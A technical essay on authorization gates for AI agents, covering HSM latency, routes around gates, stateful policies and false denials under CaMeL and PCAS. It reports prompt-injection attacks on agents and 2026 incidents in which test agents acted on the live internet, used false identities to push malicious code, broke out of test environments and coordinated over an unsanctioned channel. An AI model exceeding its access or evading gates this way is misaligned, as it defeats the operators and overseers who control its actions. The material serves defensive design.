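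Makers of network HSMs usually publish throughput. Thales rates its entry-level Luna model at 2,000 P-256 operations per second and the two larger models at 10,000 and 20,000. At 2,000 per second, the device completes an average of one operation every half millisecond, but a single signature can take longer because the device may work on several at once. The request also has to travel to the HSM, and the reply has to travel back. These figures don't include a policy check.

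### The delay over 200 tool calls

If an agent makes 200 tool calls one after another, the model takes three seconds for each, and the tools take no time, the job lasts 600 seconds without a gate. A check of *d* seconds on every call adds 200 × *d* seconds.

Some cryptographic checks are much slower than those above. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a software prototype in which an agent proves that its request satisfies a policy without revealing private facts. Preparing the input took 62 milliseconds, producing the proof took 352 and verifying it took 309, including the time to start the programs.

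| Check | Time for each check | Added to the job | Share of 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation in aiAuthZ, without a network (Kodathala) | 0.03 ms | 0.006 s | 0.001% |
| Signing and verifying in a chip's HSM (Microchip) | 6 ms | 1.2 s | 0.2% |
| Open Agent Passport on its server, without the network trip (Uchibeke) | 53 ms | 10.6 s | 1.8% |
| Open Agent Passport run locally (Uchibeke) | 174 ms | 34.8 s | 5.8% |
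| Proof that keeps private facts hidden (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández) | 723 ms | 145 s | 24% |
| Human approval of four of the 200 calls | 60 s | 240 s | 40% |

Four approvals of one minute each add more than 20 times as much delay as 200 checks by the Open Agent Passport, and an approval will probably take longer than a minute if the person is in a meeting or asleep. For an office agent, the delay objection therefore applies much more to human approval than to automatic checks. Slow proofs are a partial exception, although Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández note that an agent could produce one proof for a whole plan instead of one for each call.

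The result depends on how long the model takes. If it needed only 0.3 seconds for each call, the job would last 60 seconds and the 53-millisecond gate would lengthen it by 18%. A motor controller that sends a command every millisecond cannot wait 53 milliseconds for a decision, or even 2.9 milliseconds for a signature, so it would need a gate with speeds closer to those Reichwein claims.

### Many agents sharing one HSM

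A delay that is negligible for one agent can grow when thousands of agents share a device. If each agent needs one signature every three seconds, a network HSM that produces 2,000 signatures per second can keep up with at most 6,000 agents.

A queue forms before that limit, because requests do not arrive at even intervals. For a single queue with random arrivals and varying signing times, a standard approximation is:

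`average time at the HSM = 1 / (signatures possible per second − requests per second)`

With 3,000 agents, the HSM receives 1,000 requests per second, and each takes an average of one millisecond, including the wait. With 5,400 agents, the average is five milliseconds. Increasing the number of agents to 5,700, a rise of less than 6%, doubles the average to ten milliseconds.

Above 6,000 agents, the HSM is always busy, and the agents slow to its pace because each must wait for a signature before continuing. With 12,000 agents, the HSM needs six seconds to sign once for every agent. Each agent spends three of those seconds on its model and the other three in the queue, so the 600-second job takes 1,200 seconds.

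Bursts of requests cause delays even when the average load is well within capacity. If 5,000 agents start a scheduled job and submit their first requests together, the last request waits 2.5 seconds. Microchip's built-in HSM would reach its limit at a much lower load, about 345 signatures per second or roughly 1,000 agents, if it handles one signature at a time.

An operator can buy a faster HSM or spread the requests over several. Signing whole jobs in advance, as Weng and colleagues propose, would reduce the load far more, since a job of 200 calls would need one signature instead of 200. Extra HSMs also improve reliability, because a gate that fails closed would otherwise stop every agent whenever its only HSM broke down.

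### Whether better models make gates unnecessary

The results give this objection some support. Fable 5 refused all eight of Kodathala's scenarios. Kodathala also tested Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using 20 combinations of a task and an injection for each model. No attack succeeded, even without a defence. The gate blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and success on normal tasks fell from 100% to 80% for both models. Kodathala accepts that the gate did more harm than good where the model already resisted every attack. For an agent that does low-stakes, easily reversed work, using a good model without a gate can be reasonable.

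But these tests are small. By the same calculation as for the 879 attempts, the upper bound is about 14% for zero successes in 20 and about 31% for zero in eight. On the banking tasks, the two models still wrote seven tool calls that served the attacker while the gate was running, including payments and two password changes, and the gate blocked all seven. A call can serve an attacker without completing the attack, which may be why none of the undefended runs counted as a success.

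Other recent models did much worse on the eight scenarios. Opus 4.8, the most expensive of the 15, and GPT-5.5 each wrote a dangerous call in four of them. In another of Kodathala's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused to send out private data when the malicious instruction was in about 500 tokens of text, but tried to send it when the text was 4,000 tokens or longer. GPT-5 mini refused at every length.

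A model can also resist one attack but be vulnerable to another. In Weng and colleagues' tests, the older GPT-5 Reasoning never made an unauthorized tool call on AgentDojo, even without a defence. They then tried attacks that kept the right tool but changed the payee, the account or the amount. These succeeded in 8 of 85 cases (9.4%), but the model produced a usable tool call in only 12 cases, so the attacks changed two-thirds of its usable calls.

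Weng and colleagues found that standard injections succeeded 3% of the time against Llama3-8B, while text optimized to mislead that model succeeded 84% of the time. Llama3-8B is small and old, so the figures do not carry over to current models, but a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker who adapts.

In Kodathala's impostor cases, messages are presented as coming from the owner. Even an excellent model cannot be sure who wrote such a message if it has only the text, but a signature can establish who did.

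As models improve, they send fewer harmful calls to the gate, but it still denies some legitimate ones, so it becomes harder to justify for routine work. For large or irreversible actions, the number of attacks matters as well as the success rate. If one attack in 10,000 succeeded and a company's agents read 100,000 hostile messages a year, about ten would still succeed, and a payment cap would limit the loss from each.

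## Actions outside the gate's reach in the 2026 test incidents

A payment cap limits losses only if every payment has to go through it. The bypass objection is that an agent may be able to get the same result without going through the gate. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent allowed to grant read access to one code repository. A gate checks access granted through the dialog box, but a shell command changes the same stored permissions through code not connected to the gate, so an agent can avoid the check by using the command.

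This is a failure of complete mediation, which requires a check on every action. An agent that keeps trying needs only one open route, so gating 59 routes out of 60 does not give 98% protection. In Kodathala's tests of aiAuthZ, for instance, the model used the built-in tools that bypassed the gate. Two incidents in July 2026 showed how far agents can go when some routes are unchecked.

### Permitted internet access in the AISI runs

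The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security challenge on simulated networks 122 times using seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. The agents worked inside virtual machines, which separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI deliberately gave them access to the open internet, partly so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous uses.

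Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages do not show how often agents take such actions in ordinary use, because AISI had removed the usual filters and some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

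No agent broke out of its virtual machine. The task was confined to a simulated network, but the agents had been given access to the whole internet. AISI says that in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its limits, although agents also exceeded those limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI also writes that it had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet, but Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested* reports OpenAI as saying that both of its agent's actions used the internet in ways the prompt forbade. Even if the prompt did forbid them, nothing enforced the prohibition.

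The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. Such monitoring can limit further damage, but a gate has to approve an action before it happens.

### Failed isolation in the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet in the tests that led to the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

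In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls the Hugging Face breach a containment failure because the agents defeated the controls around them. The AISI case was an authority failure. The agents misused access they already had, so stronger containment would not have prevented it.

Both organizations are tightening access. AISI is adding the finer network controls it already used in its other evaluations, and monitoring that can block actions during a run. According to its technical report, OpenAI plans to add network and access protections across its research systems and to confine running programs more closely.

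There is no known report of a hardware gate in either incident, so neither shows that one failed. At AISI, a gate would have needed to control every outgoing connection, including uploads and messages. At OpenAI, it would also have had to withstand agents attacking the infrastructure around them. The risk of such attacks is a good reason to put the gate on separate hardware, provided there is no route around it.

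### Three paths to one database

Suppose a company uses an agent to correct addresses in its customer database. The policy allows one change for each support ticket and forbids deleting or exporting records. The agent can reach the database in three ways:

- The `update_address` tool sends each change through the gate.
- A shell can run the database's own client program with a password stored in a settings file.
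- A browser can open an administration page that asks for no password on the office network.

If the gate blocks a second change, the agent can still make the change through the shell or the browser. This problem has four usual replies.

A credential broker closes the path through the shell. The company removes the password from the settings file, changes it in case copies remain, and gives the new one only to the broker. After the gate approves a call, the broker logs in, makes the change and returns the result. The client program still starts in the shell, but the database rejects the login. Silverlock also recommends that credentials expire with the task, because long-lived ones can remain in logs and memory. The broker does not close the path through the administration page, which needs no password.

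Refusing network connections by default closes that path. The agent's machine may connect only to the gate and other addresses named in the policy, so the browser cannot load the page. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports a test of this idea in software. Its gate wraps each tool in checking code, and a tool that somebody forgets to wrap avoids the check. When the operating system refused outside connections, the unwrapped tool failed to connect, so the omission caused a visible fault instead of a silent leak.

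Network controls usually allow or block traffic by destination. Silverlock notes that they can distinguish operations or recipients only if the protocol exposes this information or a trusted machine can read the traffic. AISI's agents legitimately needed to download tools, and a site that offers tools may also accept uploads and messages, so a list of permitted sites might still have allowed some of the same actions.

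The company can also replace the shell and the browser with narrow tools, such as one that looks up a customer. In an example from Silverlock, an agent reports on a company's accounts through a tool that accepts only the identifier of a stored result. The tool posts that result to one fixed channel, in a format with numbers and a status but no free text, so a manipulated agent cannot choose another recipient or add a message. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) argues that narrow tools still need checks on their arguments, because access to a payout tool does not determine who should be paid. Narrow tools also prevent some useful work that a general tool would allow.

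The most complete reply is to check authorization where the action takes effect, as Das's design does at the payment interface. The database, or a program that handles all its traffic, refuses any change that lacks a valid authorization. This covers the shell, the browser and any direct route that nobody thought of. But every other program and employee that changes the database then needs authorization too.

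| Reply | Shell with a stored password | Administration page without a password |
|---|---|---|
| Credential broker | Closed if no usable copy of the password remains | Open |
| Network refusal by default | Closed if the database is on another machine | Closed |
| Narrow tools | Closed because the agent has no shell | Closed because the agent has no browser |
| Check at the database | Closed | Closed |

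A company cannot add its own check to a database that another firm runs, but the broker can be the enforcement point if it holds the only credentials and the outside firm rejects any request without them.

### Tests of checks at the point of effect

The available tests use software gates. Zhu and Wang listed 12 kinds of effect that an agent could produce through five interfaces, for a total of 60 routes. Their gate translates each request into a standard description of its effect, applies the policy and issues a ticket for one route. The system checks the ticket and the current state again just before making the change. A ticket obtained through a dialog box does not work in the shell, where the same request might have different default settings.

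Zhu and Wang generated 3,464 test runs with two versions of the software. The gate allowed 960 actions directly, allowed 192 after the agent obtained a new ticket, and refused 2,312. They also introduced 24 faults into the route coverage, and their checks caught all of them. These results apply only to listed routes, because the design does not search for unlisted ones.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) tested a gate that holds the credential and checks the request when the action takes effect. The researchers submitted 44 attacks directly, as if an attacker had complete control of the agent. All 44 succeeded without the gate and none with it. The gate also let through 44 matching legitimate requests. In another test, the researchers successfully made the same change through a path outside the gate. The agent had no access to that path, but the test confirms that the protection depends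 on closing such paths.

The AID-Guard prototype raised the median time for a successful action from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds, a much larger increase than the automatic gates in the earlier speed comparison caused. Its strictest policy also reduced success on normal tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points.

A developer can easily leave a route off the list. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate in the kernel, the core of an operating system. The gate's developer first claimed that all 123 paths went through it, then withdrew the claim and disclosed six ungated system calls, which are requests that programs make to the operating system. A hardware gate would need the same kind of inventory unless it controlled the only physical route to the effect, as a relay in a motor's power line does.

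### Services that act for the agent

An agent can also have a permitted service make the change for it. Suppose the policy allows the address agent to save files in a shared folder, and a program imports every spreadsheet in that folder into the customer database each night. The agent's only action is to save a spreadsheet with 10,000 changed addresses. The import program then makes the changes with its own password and network access.

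The broker and the network controls do not stop this, because the agent never contacts the database. A check at the database may not stop it either, since the company authorized the import program to make changes. The program is a confused deputy, a problem that *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) traces to Hardy's 1988 work.

Bhushan proposes passing the original authorization along the chain and narrowing it at each step. The import program would then process the agent's file with the agent's permissions, and the database would accept only one address change for each ticket. A company can require this of its own programs, but it has less control over outside services. Silverlock points out that existing standards handle one step of delegation better than a long chain.

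People can also act for an agent. The maintainer in the AISI case had the authority to accept the malicious code, and a gate at AISI could not have controlled that decision. The gate could only have stopped the agent from submitting the code or contacting the maintainer.

### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

Even if every route passes through the gate, a series of permitted actions can do harm. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a confidential document and to send messages outside the company. By doing one after the other, it can leak the document, even though each action is permitted. Similarly, an agent could split a large refund into small ones that are each permitted.

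The proposed answer is stateful authorization, in which the gate's decision depends on earlier actions as well as the current request. Write *x* for the request, *s* for the record of earlier actions and *P* for the policy:

`if P(x, s) = allow, carry out x and add it to s`

The running total that Das proposes for refunds is one such record, and it has to be up to date. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) identifies approvals based on an outdated record as the central difficulty. Suppose the policy sets a daily limit of 50 credits and the agent has spent 45. If two requests for 5 credits arrive together and the gate compares both with the old total, it will approve both and the total will reach 55. The gate must therefore check and update the total in one indivisible step.

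*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a cumulative limit with an agent that shared calendar information. Each disclosure was acceptable by itself, but together they could exceed what the user had agreed to. An agent running the model Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs without a guard, and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the stated purpose. A guard that added up the disclosures reduced the number to zero and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

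A stateful gate can also withdraw permissions as the task proceeds. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers. At the start, the agent is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. When the confidential report arrives, the gate withholds it from the model until access to the processor and the support desk has been removed and every enforcement point has confirmed the change. If a prompt injection in a ledger later tells the agent to send the account history to support, the gate blocks the transfer. Silverlock reports no measurements of this design.

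*ToolGuardian* (2026) reports a small test in which its full system correctly classified all 20 scenarios, including unsafe combinations of individually reasonable actions. The system did substantially worse without its rules on combinations and task limits. However, someone still has to anticipate each dangerous combination before a rule can cover it.

AID-Guard keeps a record for the narrower purpose of ensuring that one approval produces at most one effect. This addresses the double refund that could follow a crash in Das's program. If the payment company's reply is lost, the gate does not issue a new authorization until it has established that the first payment did not happen and can no longer go through. Tong and colleagues found no duplicate effects in 40 recovery tests on two outside services' test systems. Those tests did not cover harmful sequences of separately approved actions.

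The record also has to cover the right group of agents. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned shared channel during the Hugging Face incident. If 1,200 agents each had a limit of 50 credits, they could spend 60,000 together. A limit on their shared account would prevent this.

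### Violations that do not show in a single run

A gate can miss some violations even when it has a complete record of the agent's actions. In another example from Pandey and colleagues, a scheduling assistant is allowed to tell outsiders when a person is free but not why the person is busy. In two runs with the same busy period, the assistant offers slot 10 when the period is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it is a confidential interview. Both slots are free in both runs, so each offer looks proper, but the choice of slot reveals something about why the person is busy.

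The rule compares two runs, *t* and *t′*:

`if the request and the free times are the same in t and t′, the offers must be the same`

This rule compares runs, so a single run cannot break it. A gate that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore approve every run, including any two that together break the rule. A better model or a hardware gate would not change this, because it follows from the definition.

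Pandey and colleagues tested this with nine models acting as judges. When the judges saw the actions of one run at a time, eight never blocked the violation in 30 trials each. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked it three times and blocked a harmless comparison case once. When the judges saw both runs together, eight detected the violation every time and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17 of 30 trials. The researchers had constructed these violations themselves, and they found no such leak in 80 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scheduling agent.

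A gate could catch this leak by refusing every offer made after the agent has read the reasons, but it would also refuse harmless offers. Pandey and colleagues point to a way of preventing the leak by letting the agent see only the free times while it writes the offer. The agent then cannot reveal the reasons, but it also cannot use them to choose a more suitable slot.

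## Legitimate work refused under CaMeL and PCAS

How much harmless work a gate refuses, as in the calendar example, depends mainly on its rules. Researchers have measured these refusals for two systems, CaMeL and PCAS. Both are software, as are the newer systems tested alongside them, but a hardware gate with the same rules and information would refuse the same requests.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

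Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL at Google DeepMind in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two language models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of the system. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a channel's messages and tell him the time of a meeting. The privileged model sees the user's request but not the messages. It writes a short program to read the messages, extract the address and email Bob. The quarantined model, which has no tools, then reads the messages and returns an address. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the steps.

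An instruction hidden in the channel cannot add a step, because the privileged model never reads it. But it can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their labels to a policy, which returns a decision and a reason.

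A policy might block messages to any address that came from an untrusted source. That stops the attacker, but it also blocks the message when the address in the channel really is Bob's.

### Tasks lost on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). The tasks fall into four suites, which cover office work, Slack, banking and travel.

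*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, with three runs of each. The researchers switched only CaMeL's policy checks on and off, so the two models stayed separate throughout. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares CaMeL with an agent that has no defence, on three of the four suites.

| Tasks | Model | Completed in the comparison run | Completed with CaMeL and its policy |
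|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (*The LLMbda Calculus*) | GPT-5.2 | 66.7%, policy checks off | 37.5% |
| Banking (*The LLMbda Calculus*) | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8%, policy checks off | 37.5% |
| Three suites (*AutoDojo*) | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2%, no defence | 52.6% |
| Three suites (*AutoDojo*) | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7%, no defence | 26.3% |

Across all 97 tasks in a test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 and the SecureClaw system completed 59. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. *SecureClaw* and *The LLMbda Calculus* both present systems that compete with CaMeL, so their tests may have used a worse configuration than CaMeL's developers would have chosen. The banking suite is also small, and its 95% confidence intervals extend more than 20 percentage points either way. Still, the drop in completed tasks is large in every test.

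Many of the lost tasks require the agent to act on something it has read. In three of the banking tasks, the agent must read a file and act on its contents, for example by making a payment. CaMeL treats the file as untrusted, so its policy blocks the payment details from reaching the payment tool. On the Slack suite, CaMeL completed 7 of 21 tasks. TypeGuard, a similar system, completed 15 with its policies off and 8 with them on. Its developers observed that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

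The agent in *The LLMbda Calculus* recovers some of this work through endorsement. When the model writes its program, before it has seen any outside data, it can mark a value it expects to read later as trusted. Endorsement raised completion on the banking tasks from 62.5% to 75% with Qwen3.7-plus. It also allowed the only two successful attacks in 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the task was to follow a file's payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file. Because the gate can check only that the payment details came from a file, it can't accept the genuine bill without also accepting a forged one.

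In these tests the policy checks added little security. With the checks off, 5 attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs, because separating the two models had already stopped nearly all attacks. With the checks on, none succeeded in 588, but the agents completed only a little over half as many ordinary tasks as with the checks off. A determined attacker could probably find more ways to corrupt a value than the benchmark contains, so the checks may be worth more in practice.

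*MetaPermit* (2026) reports that some CaMeL runs failed because the privileged model wrote a program that the interpreter could not run, or left out a necessary step. These failures are not false denials, but the comparison with an undefended agent includes them. Switching only the policy checks on and off gives a better estimate of how many tasks are lost to the policy.

### How PCAS uses a record of events

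PCAS, the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems, dates from February 2026. Its developers, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), call it FORGE in the October version of their paper, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. It checks an agent's actions from outside without changing how the agent works.

PCAS records each message, tool call and result as an event and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. When the agent requests an action, the gate follows these links back to collect everything the request may depend on. It then applies rules written in Datalog, a language for logical deduction.

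Suppose an agent reads a document from an outside vendor, then a confidential file, and then asks to email somebody outside the company. The gate labels the document as tainted and the file as secret. Three rules decide the case:

`Tainted(y) if y depends on x and Tainted(x)`

`HasSecret(y) if y depends on x and HasSecret(x)`

`Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)`

The email inherits both labels through the links, so the gate refuses it. A rule that denies an action overrides one that allows it.

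PCAS can't determine which input messages influenced a model's answer, so it treats the answer as depending on all of them. An email can therefore carry a label from a document that didn't influence it. This lets fewer prohibited actions through but blocks some legitimate ones.

### PCAS compared with a policy in the prompt

For the February version, Uchibeke cites a rise in policy compliance from 48% to 93%. The October version omits this figure and instead reports violations in separate tests. In one, an injected document told the agent to send secret merger plans to an outsider. The agent did so in all five runs when only its prompt forbade it, and in none with the gate. In another, agents that assess drug safety were supposed to get approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. They made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without the gate and none with it.

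A working gate always blocks actions that its rules forbid, so task success is the more informative result. Palumbo and colleagues measured task success on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Three models attempted 164 tasks four times each, with and without the gate. All three had the written policy in their prompts.

| Measure | Policy in the prompt | Policy in the prompt and PCAS |
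|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Shop tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Average time for an airline task | 67.1 s | 70.7 s |
| Average time for a shop task | 63.8 s | 63.6 s |
| Average model cost of an airline task | 25.7 cents | 26.6 cents |

The gate took a median of less than a millisecond to make each decision, so it added little delay except when a refusal made the agent try again. In the drug safety test, where refusals were common, the average run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. All 15 answers were correct with and without the gate.

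An agent can complete more tasks when a gate stops some of its actions. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a forbidden change can silently leave a database in the wrong state, which makes the task fail. If the gate refuses the change, the agent can still do the right thing. The results for PCAS fit this explanation. On airline tasks where the gate refused at least one action, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. Where it refused nothing, success was 84.8% in both conditions.

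*Reason Less, Verify More* limits the gate's benefit to cases where the gate can decide from the system's state, the tool itself would allow a violation, and the agent is likely to attempt one. GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5% on the airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which rarely triggered a refusal, went from 82.5% to 81.0%.

The same gate reduced task success on AgentDojo. Palumbo and colleagues gave GPT-4o a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. With the reminder alone, GPT-4o completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. They then added two policies in turn.

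The stricter policy came from FIDES, another system for tracking untrusted data. It refuses any consequential action once the agent has untrusted material in its context. Task completion fell to 33.2%, and attack success to 0.6%. The other policy checks where the recipient or target of an action came from. If the user wrote Bob's address in the request, the agent may still email Bob after reading an untrusted document. Under this policy, completion was 62.5% and attack success was 0.9%. Both policies ran on the same gate with the same model, so the 29-percentage-point gain in completion came from better rules alone.

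### Four causes of a false denial

A gate that refuses every call no rule permits will also refuse legitimate work that nobody anticipated. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a gate called PAUTH that uses a language model to help derive rules from each request. On 100 tasks with complete instructions, PAUTH let every task proceed without asking the user and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. A request to "pay the usual amount" is too vague for the gate to derive a precise rule. When a rule is missing or wrong, the gate blocks the call and the user has to answer an extra question.

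Rules that are too broad can block legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline's written policy into Datalog five times. The written policy requires an approved reason only when travel insurance is the basis for a cancellation. Some translations required a reason for every cancellation, or required the customer's latest message to confirm it. Those two conditions blocked seven legitimate cancellations in 75 test runs, while a policy written by hand blocked none in 15. In a test reported in *ToolGuardian*, a cautious policy rejected a harmless administrative tool because the tool could run other programs and capture the screen.

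A gate can refuse legitimate work because its records are out of date. If a manager approves a 520-dollar refund at 10:00 but the gate's records don't update until 10:05, the gate will refuse the refund in the meantime. PCAS avoids this by waiting to decide until its record includes every event the request depends on. This adds a short delay and works only if those events reach the record. A rule can also make information expire too soon. In the drug safety test, each handover to another agent started a new session, and approvals from earlier sessions no longer counted. The gate refused 40 times for that reason. These refusals were correct under the policy, but a company willing to let approvals carry over would consider them false refusals.

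A gate that fails closed and is available 99.9% of the time would refuse about 10 of 10,000 evenly spaced actions, legitimate or not, because the gate or the network was down.

Missing or over-broad rules lead to the same decisions when the gate is in hardware, though hardware can make the rules harder to correct. Hardware helps only partly with stale context, because a protected counter can show that a list of permissions is out of date but cannot supply the current list. Hardware affects availability most. A gate on the agent's own machine can keep working when the network fails, but a separate device is one more thing that can break, lose power or become overloaded.

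### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

A low rate of false denials can still produce mostly wrong refusals. Suppose agents in a company attempt 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The gate stops all 10 and wrongly refuses 1% of the other 9,990, which is about 100. It therefore makes about 110 refusals, and 9% of them are right:

`10 / (10 + 0.01 × 9,990) ≈ 0.09`

The rate of false denials would have to fall to 0.1% for half of the refusals to be right. Measured rates can be much higher than 1%. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a gate that failed to carry out 11.1% of legitimate test cases and let through 7.7% of attempts to bypass it. Agents that relied on prompts failed to carry out 3.3% of legitimate cases and let through 89.8% of bypass attempts, although the two sets of tests differed in size and method. At a rate of 11.1%, a gate would wrongly refuse about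 1,100 of the company's 10,000 actions.

A gate can be worth having even if only 9% of its refusals are right. If each false denial costs 5 dollars of staff time and each harmful action is a fraudulent refund of 500 dollars, 100 false denials cost the company 500 dollars, while blocking 10 fraudulent refunds saves it 5,000. But if a better model attempted only 10 harmful actions per million, the same gate would make about 10,000 false denials, costing 50,000 dollars to save the same 5,000.

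### Trial runs and explained refusals

An operator can first run a gate in a mode that logs its decisions without blocking anything. People then check the log for legitimate actions the gate would have refused. The gate doesn't disrupt work during this trial, but it doesn't provide any protection either.

The faulty airline rules show how a trial can miss a mistake in the rules. Palumbo and colleagues recorded agents working without enforcement, had a language model judge each decision, and revised the rules until they matched its judgments. The recordings used for the airline rules contained only three cancellations, and all three broke the policy, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the model's judgment each time. The mistake appeared only when a customer requested a legitimate cancellation at the live gate.

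A useful trial therefore needs enough legitimate examples of each kind of action. If a rule wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate cancellations, the chance that it refuses none of *n* independent ones is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. A busy airline could collect 299 cancellations in a day, but a company might need years to collect as many examples of a rare action such as closing a subsidiary's bank account.

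The gate can also return a reason with each refusal so that the agent can try something else. In one demonstration, a coding agent using PCAS tried to publish a change without a security scan. The gate blocked the change and reported that the scan was missing. The agent ran the scan, found that its code would let an attacker tamper with database commands, fixed the fault and published the corrected version.

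Whether explaining a refusal helps the agent depends on the rule. Agents still completed 76.5% of airline runs and 82.4% of shop runs that had at least one refusal. On AgentDojo, they completed 36 of 151 such runs under the policy that checks each recipient and target, and only 10 of 287 under the FIDES policy. A shop agent can respond to a refusal by asking the customer for confirmation. Under the FIDES policy, an agent often has no permitted action left after it reads an untrusted document, because it cannot undo having read it.

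An explanation is more useful before the work begins. Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's whole program in advance and return an example of how it could break a rule, so that the model can repair the program. If isolating a computer from the network requires approval, the agent learns this before it spends an hour investigating the alert. However, the check simplifies loops, so it can reject a safe plan.

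### Human approval and narrower rules

When a rule refuses an action, the gate can send it to a person for approval instead of ending the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that FIDES completed 75.7% of AgentDojo tasks this way, with a human approval load of 36.8. A new planner called Prudentia completed 73.2% with a load of 19.2. Palumbo and colleagues found that FIDES completed 33.2% when its policy simply refused, but they tested it with a different model, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much human approval recovers. Human approval also depends on people judging the requests well, which becomes harder as the requests multiply.

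An approval doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the job. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left 68 of 3,300 approved actions incomplete, or about 2%. In one case, the user had approved two changes, but the agent made one and asked again about the other. A better gate would not fix this, because the gate had already allowed the actions.

The operator can also apply strict rules only to irreversible actions and check the rest lightly. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, including all 10 harmful ones. With the same 1% error rate, the gate would wrongly refuse about two actions and correctly refuse 10, so 84% of its refusals would be right.

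*LivePI* (2026) provides some evidence for narrow rules. The researchers took a set of standard policies and added seven rules for sensitive matters such as cryptocurrency wallets, firewall settings and private information. No attack in their tests succeeded, and they report little effect on a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks. They wrote the rules for the same environments where they tested the attacks, so the rules might work less well against attacks they did not anticipate.

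Applying the strict rules only to irreversible actions has a weakness, because somebody has to decide which actions are irreversible and may get it wrong. Changing a customer's address looks easy to undo, but not after a parcel has gone to the wrong house. If three of the 10 harmful actions were among the 9,800 that the company considered reversible, the strict rules would miss all three. For most office agents, this is still a better starting point than applying the strictest policy to everything, provided that somebody reviews the list of irreversible actions after a harmful action gets through.

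### Correcting a rule fixed in silicon

All these replies assume that the operator can change a bad rule. In software, an engineer who finds that the airline gate requires a reason for every cancellation can correct the rule and restart the gate the same day. If the rule is built into a chip's circuits, correcting it means designing and manufacturing a new chip, then replacing the old one in every machine. During the three to five years that Das allows for designing a chip, the operator would have to bypass the gate or let it keep refusing legitimate cancellations.

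Fixed circuits therefore suit simple limits that should never change, such as a maximum motor speed, but not business rules, which change too often. Reichwein's reported prototypes use FPGAs, which can be reconfigured without manufacturing a new chip, but the gate then has to control who may reconfigure them.

The usual engineering answer is to fix the checking mechanism in hardware and store the rules as data that an authorized person can replace. The operator signs each new policy with a secret key, and the gate holds the matching public key. Write *P′* for the new policy, *v′* for its version number and *v* for the version now installed:

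`install P′ only if the signature on (P′, v′) is valid and v′ > v`

An old policy still has a valid signature, so without the version check an attacker could reinstall last year's policy with its higher refund cap. Like the list of used authorizations, *v* must be in protected storage, or an attacker could reset it. If a new policy turns out to be wrong, the operator must sign the old rules again under a higher version number to restore them.

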